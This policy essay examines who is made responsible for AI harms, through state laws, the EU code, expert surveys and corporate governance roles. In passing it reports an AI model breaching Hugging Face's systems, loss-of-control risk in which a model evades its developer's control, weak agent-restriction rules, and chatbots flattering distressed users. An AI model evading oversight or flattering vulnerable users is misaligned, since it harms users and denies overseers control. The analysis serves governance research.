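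These tests are regular, but no safety framework requires them. OpenAI has not said what result would stop a release, although it has done so for biological weapons. Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor the governance framework it wrote in 2026 sets a threshold for users' mental health, and Anthropic revised its policy repeatedly during 2026 without adding one.

This counts against the ownership view's prediction that companies will list a harm within a few revisions after it gains an owner. A defender could fairly reply that the harm still has only a partial owner. The interest view predicted the outcome better, since the companies dealt with the harm in blog posts and product settings that they can change whenever they like. The severity view also fits, because the deaths happen one at a time and OpenAI can change the model between them.

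The ownership view better explains how companies respond. OpenAI introduced more protections for distressed users in the three months after August 2025 than in the previous two years, though the danger to those users had not suddenly become more severe. But knowledge of the problem was also growing, and some of those protections would probably have come anyway.

Lawsuits may even make the harm harder to measure. The states' October complaints quote OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face breach, so a company that publishes an embarrassing figure can expect to have it quoted against it in court. To its credit, OpenAI published its distress estimates while the Raines were suing it, but this risk may help explain why it has not published a second set. A law requiring every developer to report the same measures would remove the disadvantage of being candid.

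### Comparing the money with cybersecurity

In December 2025, OpenAI announced up to $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health. That is its largest published sum for mental health, and one five-hundredth of the $1 billion it offered cyber defenders.

The ratio exaggerates the difference, because the grants are cash and most of the $1 billion is not. OpenAI also hasn't published what it spends on training models to respond to distress, paying clinicians, reviewing alarms or testing long conversations. Nearly all of that work happens inside the company, so it isn't counted as a gift. Legal costs and settlements are also spending on the problem, but they do little for current users.

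The two problems also call for different kinds of help. A water company can use an AI model to find flaws in its own code, but a distressed user can't repair ChatGPT, so more access wouldn't help. Money might help the crisis lines that chatbots refer users to. OpenAI refers users to 988 and Samaritans but has not announced a payment to either that comes close to its offer to utilities.

Release decisions avoid some of these accounting problems. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back models over cyber risks, but neither is known to have held back a finished model because it might harm people in distress. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o only after it had reached users.

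## Does responsibility in law fall where the harm falls?

Lawsuits assign responsibility only after a harm has occurred, but legislators can assign it in advance. California, New York and the European Union now specify which risks AI developers must manage. Their lists are short, like the companies' own. Responsibility for many other harms falls on the organisations that use AI, on several companies at once, or on nobody in particular.

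### Two American laws and a European code

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill from the year before, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It defines a "catastrophic risk" by both size and cause. The developer's model must threaten to contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in the wording reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). All of that harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

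- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition's wording about human oversight probably excludes an attack on a power company in which criminals direct a model through each step, however much damage it does, because humans are supervising the model. Cyberattack has some of the strongest owners of any risk, yet the law seems to count it only when the model acts more or less alone.

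New York adopted the same definition by amending its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed the Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, having already agreed changes with the legislature. She complained that the Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed the changes in March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states now define catastrophic risk identically. Both exclude lawful activity by the federal government, and information that people could find in much the same form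 without an AI model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has no minimum number of deaths and no single-incident rule. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over those. Manipulation is the main difference from the American laws, and OpenAI brought it back in the document it wrote to comply.

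The table applies these rules to six invented cases. The answers are original judgements, and no court has tested them.

| Case | California and New York | The EU code's four named risks |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives terrorists expert help with a nerve agent that kills 60 people | Covered | Covered |
| A criminal directs a model through an attack on a hospital network, and 60 patients die | Probably not covered | Covered |
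| A model acting alone steals $1.2 billion | Covered | Covered |
| A political group uses a model to mislead millions of voters | Not covered | Covered |
| A chatbot encourages 60 users to kill themselves over two years | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| A lender's model unfairly refuses 100,000 loans | Not covered | Not covered, but other EU rules apply |

The suicides would fall outside the American definition even if they all happened on one day. California generally treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime from murder, and the definition doesn't mention it.

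### Why legislators drew the line there

California's legislators knew about many of the harms they left out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a May hearing, compares the most advanced ("frontier") models with simpler tools that score job applicants, tenants and patients. Hundreds of hospitals used one such tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a later study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. The paper calls the risks of these simpler tools "concrete, common" and those of frontier models "speculative and remote", but adds that the latter could have catastrophic or even existential consequences, which is essentially the severity view.

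The committee returned to the subject that September in its analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025). It described people forming intimate bonds with chatbots that flatter them and warned that a few powerful actors could use such chatbots to sway much of the population. The bill's definition covers neither that danger nor harm to the users.

The analysis also lists changes that legislators made in response to the bill's opponents, who included several technology industry groups. The legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. Loss of control, for example, counts as an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's model breached Hugging Face's systems in 2026, nobody was reported hurt, so that category alone would not have required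 OpenAI to report the breach to the state.

These concessions fit the interest view, but they mostly weakened the state's supervision of developers rather than removing dangers from the list. Anthropic's support for the bill also fits the interest view, because the law made its competitors publish the kind of document it already had. But the company could have avoided legal duties and penalties by opposing the bill.

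Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. That could work well for CBRN weapons and loss of control, but it is less promising for other harms because the law makes developers assess and report only the risks already in its definition.

### What 272 experts believed

The largest recent ranking of AI risks differs on which are worst. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from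 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

To rate severity, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. "Substantial" harm included up to 99 casualties, and "severe" harm up to a million deaths. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable but less tangible harm, such as a global collapse of democracy. An incident that killed 51 people could count as catastrophic under California law but would be only "substantial" on this scale.

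The experts did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and again on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe with existing practices | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
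| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The differences in average severity are tiny, so the order means little. It matters more that American law covers only some of these risks, namely weapons, some cyberattacks and some dangerous capabilities. A definition that requires a single incident can't cover a race between companies or a gradual concentration of wealth, however severe experts think they are.

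Emotional dependence on chatbots falls under "overreliance and unsafe use", which ranked 20th of 24 risks for severity but eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. The severity scale may explain part of the difference, because its ten areas of harm include property, privacy and democratic norms but not psychological harm. An expert could count a suicide as physical harm, but no area clearly covered a mental breakdown.

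### The most vulnerable and the most responsible

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for addressing it. They considered users and "affected stakeholders" the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders are people an AI system affects whether or not they use it, such as a loan applicant whom a bank's model rejects. Developers typically got a vulnerability rating of 3 or 4, because they could face lawsuits and bad publicity, and companies that supply computing power or data mostly got a 2.

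For responsibility, the order was almost reversed. Developers of general-purpose models had medians of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Affected stakeholders had medians of 2 or 3 for most risks. Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own work or products, were in between, with moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

Some experts disagreed. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that manufacturers would make only blunt knives if the law blamed them for stabbings. The comparison is weaker for a chatbot that reinforces someone's delusions, because the developer has shaped how the chatbot responds and can change those responses after the sale.

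A gap between vulnerability and responsibility can be reasonable. Airline passengers are more vulnerable to a crash than the plane's manufacturer is, but no one expects them to inspect the engines. Saeri and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries address this gap with compulsory standards, enforcement and liability, and that comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing. Without them, people who are harmed can do little to make the responsible company act.

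The study measured responsibility with one score that combined obligation, ability and causal influence. A high score for developers could therefore mean that they ought to act, are best able to act, or cause the problem. It doesn't show that anyone at a developer company has the duty and authority of a risk owner.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, had no influence on the data, analysis or conclusions. As a deployer, the bank benefits if people see developers as mainly responsible. The experts answered anonymously, and only nine of those who named their type of employer worked for frontier AI companies, so developers had little chance to argue the opposite.

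The percentages are experts' beliefs, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030 if existing practices continued. If they were right, about two of those 18 risks would, on average, cause one by then, though one disaster might count under several risks. People who agree to answer a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. But the experts answered before Anthropic announced what Claude Mythos Preview could do, so their estimates for cyberattacks might now be higher.

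The financial part of the scale is another reason for caution. US agencies often value preventing one death at around $10 million or more. At that rate, a million deaths would equal at least $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion that the scale also counted as catastrophic. An expert who gave cyberattacks a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of expensive disruption rather than mass death.

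### The case for making deployers answer

Many decisions that make AI dangerous are made after the developer has finished its work. A hospital decides whether a model may sort emergency patients, and a company decides whether an AI agent may delete files or only read them. The developer can't test every such use in advance, and it doesn't know the hospital's patients. For similar reasons, older industries require safety staff where a product is used as well as where it is made. Airlines have to manage safety even though they don't build planes, and hospitals report drug reactions that never appeared in the manufacturer's trials.

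The EU's AI Act follows this approach for uses it classifies as high-risk, such as scoring loan applicants, screening job candidates and triaging patients. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, deployers of high-risk systems must arrange human oversight and monitoring, and both deployers and providers must report serious incidents. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, ensure that their input data is relevant, and keep logs. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name takes on the provider's heavier duties.

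American banking regulators took a similar approach in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risk that a bank's quantitative models are wrong or that staff misuse them. A bank had to manage this risk even if it had bought the model from someone else. Banks commonly divide this work into three lines of defence. The staff who build or use a model are responsible for it, a separate team checks it, and internal auditors check that both groups are doing their jobs.

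The guidance's central requirement was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. Under the guidance, this depends on their incentives, competence and influence. These conditions are close to the tests for a risk owner, because a reviewer who understands the model but can't stop anyone using it can provide little effective challenge. For example, a bank's validation team would need access to the bank's records to notice that a lending model rejects too many applicants from one district, and enough authority to suspend the model while someone fixes it.

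The main objection is that deployers can't do some of the most important work. Researchers who study what happens inside a model need access to its internal calculations, and often to earlier versions from its training. A developer can also see attacks across thousands of customers, while each customer sees only its own. Saeri and colleagues add that for the most severe harms, deployers or users would act too late or on too small a scale. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, even a well-run hospital that uses it for paperwork can't prevent that.

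The best place for a risk owner therefore depends on the harm. A bank is well placed to find unfair lending, and a developer is better placed to stop a model helping with weapons. When someone becomes delusional while using ChatGPT at home, there is usually no deployer other than OpenAI. The AI Act doesn't impose deployers' duties on people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons, and it would make little sense to ask a person in distress to monitor the system.

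### When a harm passes through several companies

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an AI product depends on several companies. Its main example is an invented hospital where doctors dictate their notes to a transcription model, which adds them to patients' electronic records. A second company's model reads the records and warns staff which patients may be developing sepsis.

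The transcription company releases an update that improves its model overall but makes it worse at recognising a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The errors enter the records, and the sepsis model begins to underestimate the danger to some patients. Staff respond too slowly, and several hospitals stop paying for the sepsis model, although the company that makes it did nothing wrong. The transcription company may never learn that it caused the problem.

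Each company can plausibly blame another. Hopkins and colleagues call this a "nobody's fault" environment. They divide possible responses into recourse, which stops the harm; repair, which puts things right; reparation, which compensates the people affected; and prevention. Each response must be practical, and the companies needed to carry it out must either agree to it or have no choice. A patient usually has little power over any of these companies.

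Who can help the hospital depends on the structure of the market. If one company owns the whole system, it can trace the fault and fix it, but outsiders can't see what went wrong, and the company can blame the way the hospital installed its product. If many small companies compete, the hospital can easily switch to another sepsis model, but the new one may rely on the same faulty transcription. If one company supplies all the models and another runs the records system, the records company may notice the change, but the hospital might have to give up a whole bundle of products to get rid of one. Responsibility doesn't naturally reach the right company in any of these three arrangements.

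This is a thought experiment based on earlier research and company documents, without interviews or fieldwork, so it can't show how often such cases occur. But similar failures occur in ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stranded huge numbers of air travellers, and Delta Air Lines sued the company for hundreds of millions of dollars. Unlike Delta, a patient with sepsis might be unable to identify the cause of the harm or afford a lawyer.

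Sometimes the law holds the deployer responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer didn't need to know who had built the chatbot. This makes it much easier to seek compensation, but it doesn't ensure that the company able to fix the model learns of the problem.

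Hopkins and colleagues leave emotional attachment and overreliance out of their analysis because these can arise even with a single, simple AI product. When OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot, it can't blame another company in the chain. The main difficulty in the ChatGPT cases is proving what the conversations caused.

### Copied lists and new offices

The American laws mostly adopted the companies' existing practice. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". The Act requires large developers to have one, as California's law does. Before legislators acted, companies also commonly listed the dangers that the state laws cover.

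The two states copied selectively from the companies' frameworks. Half of the twelve frameworks that METR compared listed automated AI research, but neither state's law names it, perhaps because faster research doesn't injure anyone directly. The European code names manipulation, which most companies' frameworks did not, and Google DeepMind added it only after the code appeared. The American laws may therefore have reinforced the companies' choices, while the European code may have changed some of them.

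Existing owners had less influence on which dangers the laws cover. The American definition includes loss of control, which had no outside owner in 2023, but not child sexual abuse material, which has strong owners. But legislators relied on existing agencies to supervise developers. In California, reports of serious incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services. New York gives the job to a new office inside its Department of Financial Services, which also sets the state's cybersecurity rules for banks.

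New York requires much less of AI developers than of banks. A bank's security chief must report to its governing body on cyber risk. A large AI developer must give the state the names of three contacts, whose only duty under the law is to answer inquiries. The developer must also describe its internal governance, but the law doesn't require it to name an executive who can stop a release. A future regulation might require this, since Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad.

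The new office should at least have money, because large developers must pay its costs. The penalties are modest, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law applies in full only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Victims of a catastrophe can't sue under this law, but they keep any rights they have under other laws. The developer may argue that someone else was responsible. California's companion-chatbot law does let injured users sue.

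The two states also give officials different powers to reconsider their laws. California's Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions no similar review of which dangers count as catastrophic. From 2028, New York's office will publish an annual report in which it can recommend any change to the law, so it could propose adding manipulation or harm to users' mental health.

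## Does naming a responsible person reduce harm?

The Attorneys General who asked AI companies to make named executives responsible for chatbot harms assumed that harm decreases when someone has to answer for it. Banks, software companies and government agencies have appointed people on the same assumption since the 1990s. These appointees sometimes reduce the harm, but they also sometimes put much of their effort into protecting their employer or themselves.

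### Protecting the institution first

James Lam became chief risk officer of the finance company GE Capital in 1993 and was probably the first person with that title, according to *Organizational responses to risk* (Power, 2009). Many other companies later created the post. *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004) dates the boom in risk management to 1995, when Barings bank collapsed and Shell tried to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform. Shell had calculated that sinking it would do the least environmental damage, but customers boycotted its petrol stations, particularly in Germany. Companies learned that they could lose money over a risk their own experts considered small.

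Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, distinguished primary risk from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts are badly wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation because of it. Power argued that professions, insurers and governments were putting more effort into secondary risk, which was rational for each of them but bad for the people who relied on them.

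A person with a clear duty can respond by doing something that is easy to document but makes little difference to the harm. Power gives the example of university references, which became blander over the years until employers learned so little from them that they hired consultants to check applicants instead. Power also reported that the press expected British accountants and lawyers to respond to new money-laundering rules with a wave of defensive reports.

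An executive responsible for distressed chatbot users would face similar temptations, partly because detecting more harm can make them look worse. Suppose a company's chatbot contributes to 1,000 breakdowns a year, but the company hears about only 50. A new executive reduces the number to 800 and sets up a reporting system that catches 30 per cent of them. The company then knows of 240 cases, almost five times as many as before, although the chatbot harmed 200 fewer people. A board that looks only at known cases will think the problem has got worse, which the executive could have avoided by never setting up the reporting system.

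Power considers the reply that a company whose main asset is its reputation has to manage primary risks well to keep it. This is often true of harms that customers can see and trace to the company. It is less true of a breakdown that develops over months of private conversation, because looking for such cases may damage the company's reputation more than ignoring them.

The CFO's *Ahead of risk or a head of risk?* reports Power's doubts about the role of chief risk officer. Power asks whether the officer is responsible for risk itself or only for the systems that manage it. The post can become a dumping ground for problems or a way to show that the company takes an issue seriously, and its holder is convenient to blame. Power also asks whether a company misses some risks when it divides responsibility among its staff. A harm that nobody foresaw is especially likely to be missed, because nobody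 had a reason to assign it.

*A theory of risk colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) distinguishes societal risks, which threaten the public and its environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the regulator or the legitimacy of its methods. Pressure to make regulation more coherent, open and accountable creates institutional risks because it exposes the limits of what any regulator can do. At first, regulators find it useful to describe their work in terms of risk because, as Power noticed in Britain, this lets them say in advance that some things will go wrong. Later, as a regulator manages institutional risks, it begins to see societal risks differently, which can create new institutional risks.

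The effect isn't always bad, since a regulator that fears a scandal over chatbots may investigate them sooner. But critics could blame New York's new AI office for accepting a framework that left out the cause of a disaster. The office could prepare for this by investigating the dangers that frameworks omit, though checking only that each framework has the sections the law requires would be cheaper and easier to defend. Appointing an owner may therefore draw attention mainly to harms that threaten the owner.

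### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the opposite danger, which he called the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the results. AI companies have the same problem. One team chooses which answers to reward in training, another gives the model a longer memory, a manager sets the release date, and a lawyer approves the warnings. If users become delusional, each of these employees may have acted reasonably on the information they had.

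In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson recommended making particular people responsible in advance for overseeing how an organisation makes its decisions. He rejected automatically blaming the person at the top, which can punish someone for decisions they couldn't have influenced. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that lets every individual off. He wanted stronger independent commissions, which would identify who should prevent the next failure as well as who caused the last one.

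An owner of this kind can notice combinations that no single team would see. For example, a longer memory and a more flattering style might each pass its own tests but be dangerous together. Naming the owner in advance can also make blame fairer. If Gusfield and Douglas are right, people will hold someone responsible for a disaster anyway, and it is better if that person had the power to prevent it.

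### Security chiefs and breaches

Cybersecurity should offer the best evidence, because companies have appointed chief information security officers (CISOs) since Citicorp created the post in the 1990s. Most studies of security leadership, however, look for associations, which can't establish cause. *The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches* (Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, 2013) found that companies with an IT executive in their top management team were less likely to have a breach. But *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) found that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report breaches than companies without one, though the difference was smaller when the committee was well established.

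Neither study shows what would happen if a particular company appointed a security chief. Companies often create such posts after an attack or because they are attractive targets, which makes the posts look harmful. Well-run companies may both promote their security staff and keep their software up to date, which makes the posts look more useful than they are. A new committee may also uncover breaches that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

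Two legal cases tested how far security chiefs can be held personally liable. In 2016, hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. He hid the breach from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was already investigating an earlier one at Uber. In October 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Sullivan's defenders argued that other people at Uber had known about the payment, but prosecutors charged no other Uber executive.

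Timothy Brown ran security at SolarWinds, a software company whose updates Russian hackers had used to break into US government agencies. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Brown and the company, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. The SEC's evidence included Brown's own internal presentations, which warned that important systems were vulnerable. A federal judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

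Sullivan's case gives security chiefs a good reason to report breaches promptly, because the jury convicted him of hiding a breach rather than of failing to prevent one. Brown's case gives them a reason to be careful about putting warnings in writing. Although the SEC eventually dropped the case, two years as a defendant is a punishment in itself. In a 2024 survey by the security company Proofpoint, about two-thirds of chief information security officers said they were worried about personal liability, and 72 per cent said they would not join a company that didn't insure its officers against it.

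Insurance protects the officer without making computers any safer. But fear of liability can still help, because a candidate who might have to answer for a breach in court has good reason to insist on a larger budget and direct access to the board before taking the job.

### Ethics owners in technology companies

Technology companies tried something similar before they had frontier safety frameworks. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed people employed to handle ethical problems at Silicon Valley companies, whom they called "ethics owners". These people had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that talented engineers can work out what is right for themselves, that technology can solve most problems, and that the market limits what a company can afford to do. An ethics owner could suggest a new checklist or a better test without challenging any of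 them, but could not easily suggest abandoning a profitable product.

Later interviews found that many of the obstacles remained. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that staff responsible for AI ethics struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their results were hard to express in the numbers that companies used to reward people, and managers reorganised teams so often that the staff lost the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. As a result, raising ethical problems was a considerable personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reported that companies often acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity.

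These studies describe what the work was like for the people who did it, but they don't measure whether the work made products less harmful. People with frustrating jobs may also be more willing to give interviews.

Risk officers don't always need formal authority. Mikes (2016), in *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer*, studied two chief risk officers who had little formal authority and few resources, but who turned standard tools into a process that their organisations accepted as legitimate. One worked at a power company and the other at a toy manufacturer, according to an earlier version of the study. Both relied on informal networks, which take years to build. The constant reorganisations that Ali, Christin and colleagues describe would destroy such networks, so this approach may be hard to copy in a fast-growing AI company. Both cases were also successes, so we can't tell from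 them how often officers with little authority fail.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than most ethics owners had. The officer approves decisions about models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and interprets the policy where it is unclear. The officer and the chief executive jointly propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. Anthropic announced in 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over the post. Kaplan's objections are harder to ignore than a junior manager's because he co-founded the company, but as chief science officer he has little independence from its research.

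The officer and the chief executive make the final decisions together, but Anthropic's approval procedure has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. The officer has a veto if both must agree, but is only an influential adviser if the chief executive's view prevails.

Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of these decisions afterwards. However, both must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose similar dangers anyway. This extra check is sensible because any company that wants to go ahead will find that argument convenient.

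Staff who believe Anthropic is breaking its policy can complain anonymously to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. The board gets a quarterly update on these complaints, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the officer. Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation and to commission an outside review roughly once a year. That review covers whether the company followed its procedures, so the reviewers could confirm that the officer approved a release properly without considering whether the release was wise.

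The officer is responsible for carrying out the policy, which covers only a few risks, including biological weapons. Harms the policy leaves out, such as a user's breakdown, are therefore not part of the job. Giving the officer more power would improve the response to risks the policy already covers, but wouldn't necessarily add new risks to it.

OpenAI relies more on a committee. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards for each release that the Preparedness Framework covers. The group can recommend the release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Short terms bring in new people, but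 they mean that a member who challenges leadership may not be reappointed.

The main check on OpenAI's leadership is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports and reverse decisions. It has more power than the advisory group but is further from the daily work, so it depends on others to tell it when something is wrong. Employees can help by reporting possible violations, and can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation.

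In its document for regulators, OpenAI assigns legal responsibility to companies rather than people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for European purposes. A regulator knows which company to fine, but an injured user can't learn from the document which executive should have prevented the injury. When OpenAI published the document in May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The document refers readers to that framework for more detail on how OpenAI makes release decisions.

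### What outsiders can verify

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20 per cent. The table gives some of the governance scores for five companies. The study assessed Anthropic's policy before version 3.0.

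| Company | Executive risk officer | Ability to challenge management | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| G42 | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 25% | 90% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 12% |

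No company did well on everything. Anthropic had the most clearly designated officer but fewer strengths in providing people who could challenge that officer, while OpenAI had a strong board committee but no comparable officer. Microsoft scored highest of the twelve, at 75 per cent, on a separate criterion for naming risk owners, because it gives designated senior executives the authority to manage risk.

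A company that copied the best governance practice for each criterion from the other eleven companies would score 75 per cent. The gap between this score and the median was larger for governance than for any other part of the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow many governance practices from banks, airlines and nuclear operators, whereas good methods for estimating AI risks may not exist yet. If so, companies could improve their governance without waiting for new research.

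The scores measure what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present rather than whether it was good. A company may have strong internal checks that it doesn't publish, and a company with less capable models may find it easy to promise checks that it rarely has to carry out. G42's higher governance score is therefore no evidence that its models do less harm than Google DeepMind's.

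Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for their commitments to look for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. This supports Power's concern about risks that no named owner is responsible for. A company could appoint an excellent officer for each risk on its list and still have nobody looking for risks that aren't on it.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls the AI agents that developers use to write their own code. It combines published frameworks, laws and other public documents into a description of a generic developer. It then uses a method from safety engineering to identify who takes each safety action and what information they use to judge whether it is working.

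Four actions had no publicly named person or body to carry them out:

- deciding who and what may have access to the company's systems;
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter;
- pausing, restricting or redirecting an AI system;
- reporting incidents.

The second is a particular concern because California's law requires it, so outsiders would expect to be able to check who does it. Carlucci and colleagues also found a named role with the authority to expand an AI system's use, but none with the authority to reduce it. Similarly, public documents described the software tools that restrict what agents can do, but not who writes the rules those tools enforce. The restrictions could gradually weaken through rule changes that each look harmless.

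Companies may have risk owners they haven't disclosed, so Carlucci and colleagues don't claim that nobody does these jobs. Their use of a generic developer also leaves out differences between companies. Anthropic's policy, for example, names an officer who must approve certain model releases, though someone else may be responsible for stopping an agent already at work. Analysts using the same method could also reach different conclusions about who controls what. The finding is mainly about accountability, because a regulator can't question the person responsible for pausing a dangerous system without knowing who that is.

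### When an owner is likely to help

A named owner is most likely to reduce harm when they have authority over the product. To protect distressed users, the owner would need the power to delay or withdraw an update that makes the model more flattering. Without that power, they could only write warnings. The officers in the Mikes study managed with little formal power, but they were introducing a process that their colleagues came to accept. Delaying a profitable launch is likely to meet more resistance.

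The owner also needs a budget, part of which should pay for finding harm. An executive would need staff to review conversations and researchers to find out what happened to users afterwards. The board would have to expect known cases to rise at first and not treat that as a failure. It could judge the executive by yearly estimates of the true number of cases, made with the same method each time, rather than by the number of complaints.

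Independence is harder to arrange because it conflicts with authority. The people who run a product can change it quickly, but their pay and careers often depend on its success. Banks separate the staff who own a model's risks from the team that checks them. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell which of these roles Anthropic's officer was meant to have. A company could make one executive responsible for reducing harm to users and have another check the results, provided the second did not report to the first or to the head of the product.

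Even a well-funded and independent owner may gradually start protecting the company if only people inside it ask questions. An outside forum, such as a regulator or a court, can ask why the owner rejected a safeguard and what happened next. But the forum also affects how honest the owner will be. Power recommended accepting that reasonable judgements sometimes turn out badly, while still dealing with outright rogues. For AI companies, a regulator could punish concealment, as the court did with Sullivan, but treat an early report of a new harm more leniently. Injured users would still need access to their conversation records, or this leniency would protect companies and disadvantage users.

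No study has compared harm to users at AI companies with and without such an owner. If New York required large developers to appoint one, they could be compared with smaller developers, which would be exempt. But there are few large developers, and they differ from small ones in many other ways. It would be more informative to compare the same companies before and after the appointment, using measures of harm that the new executives did not choose.
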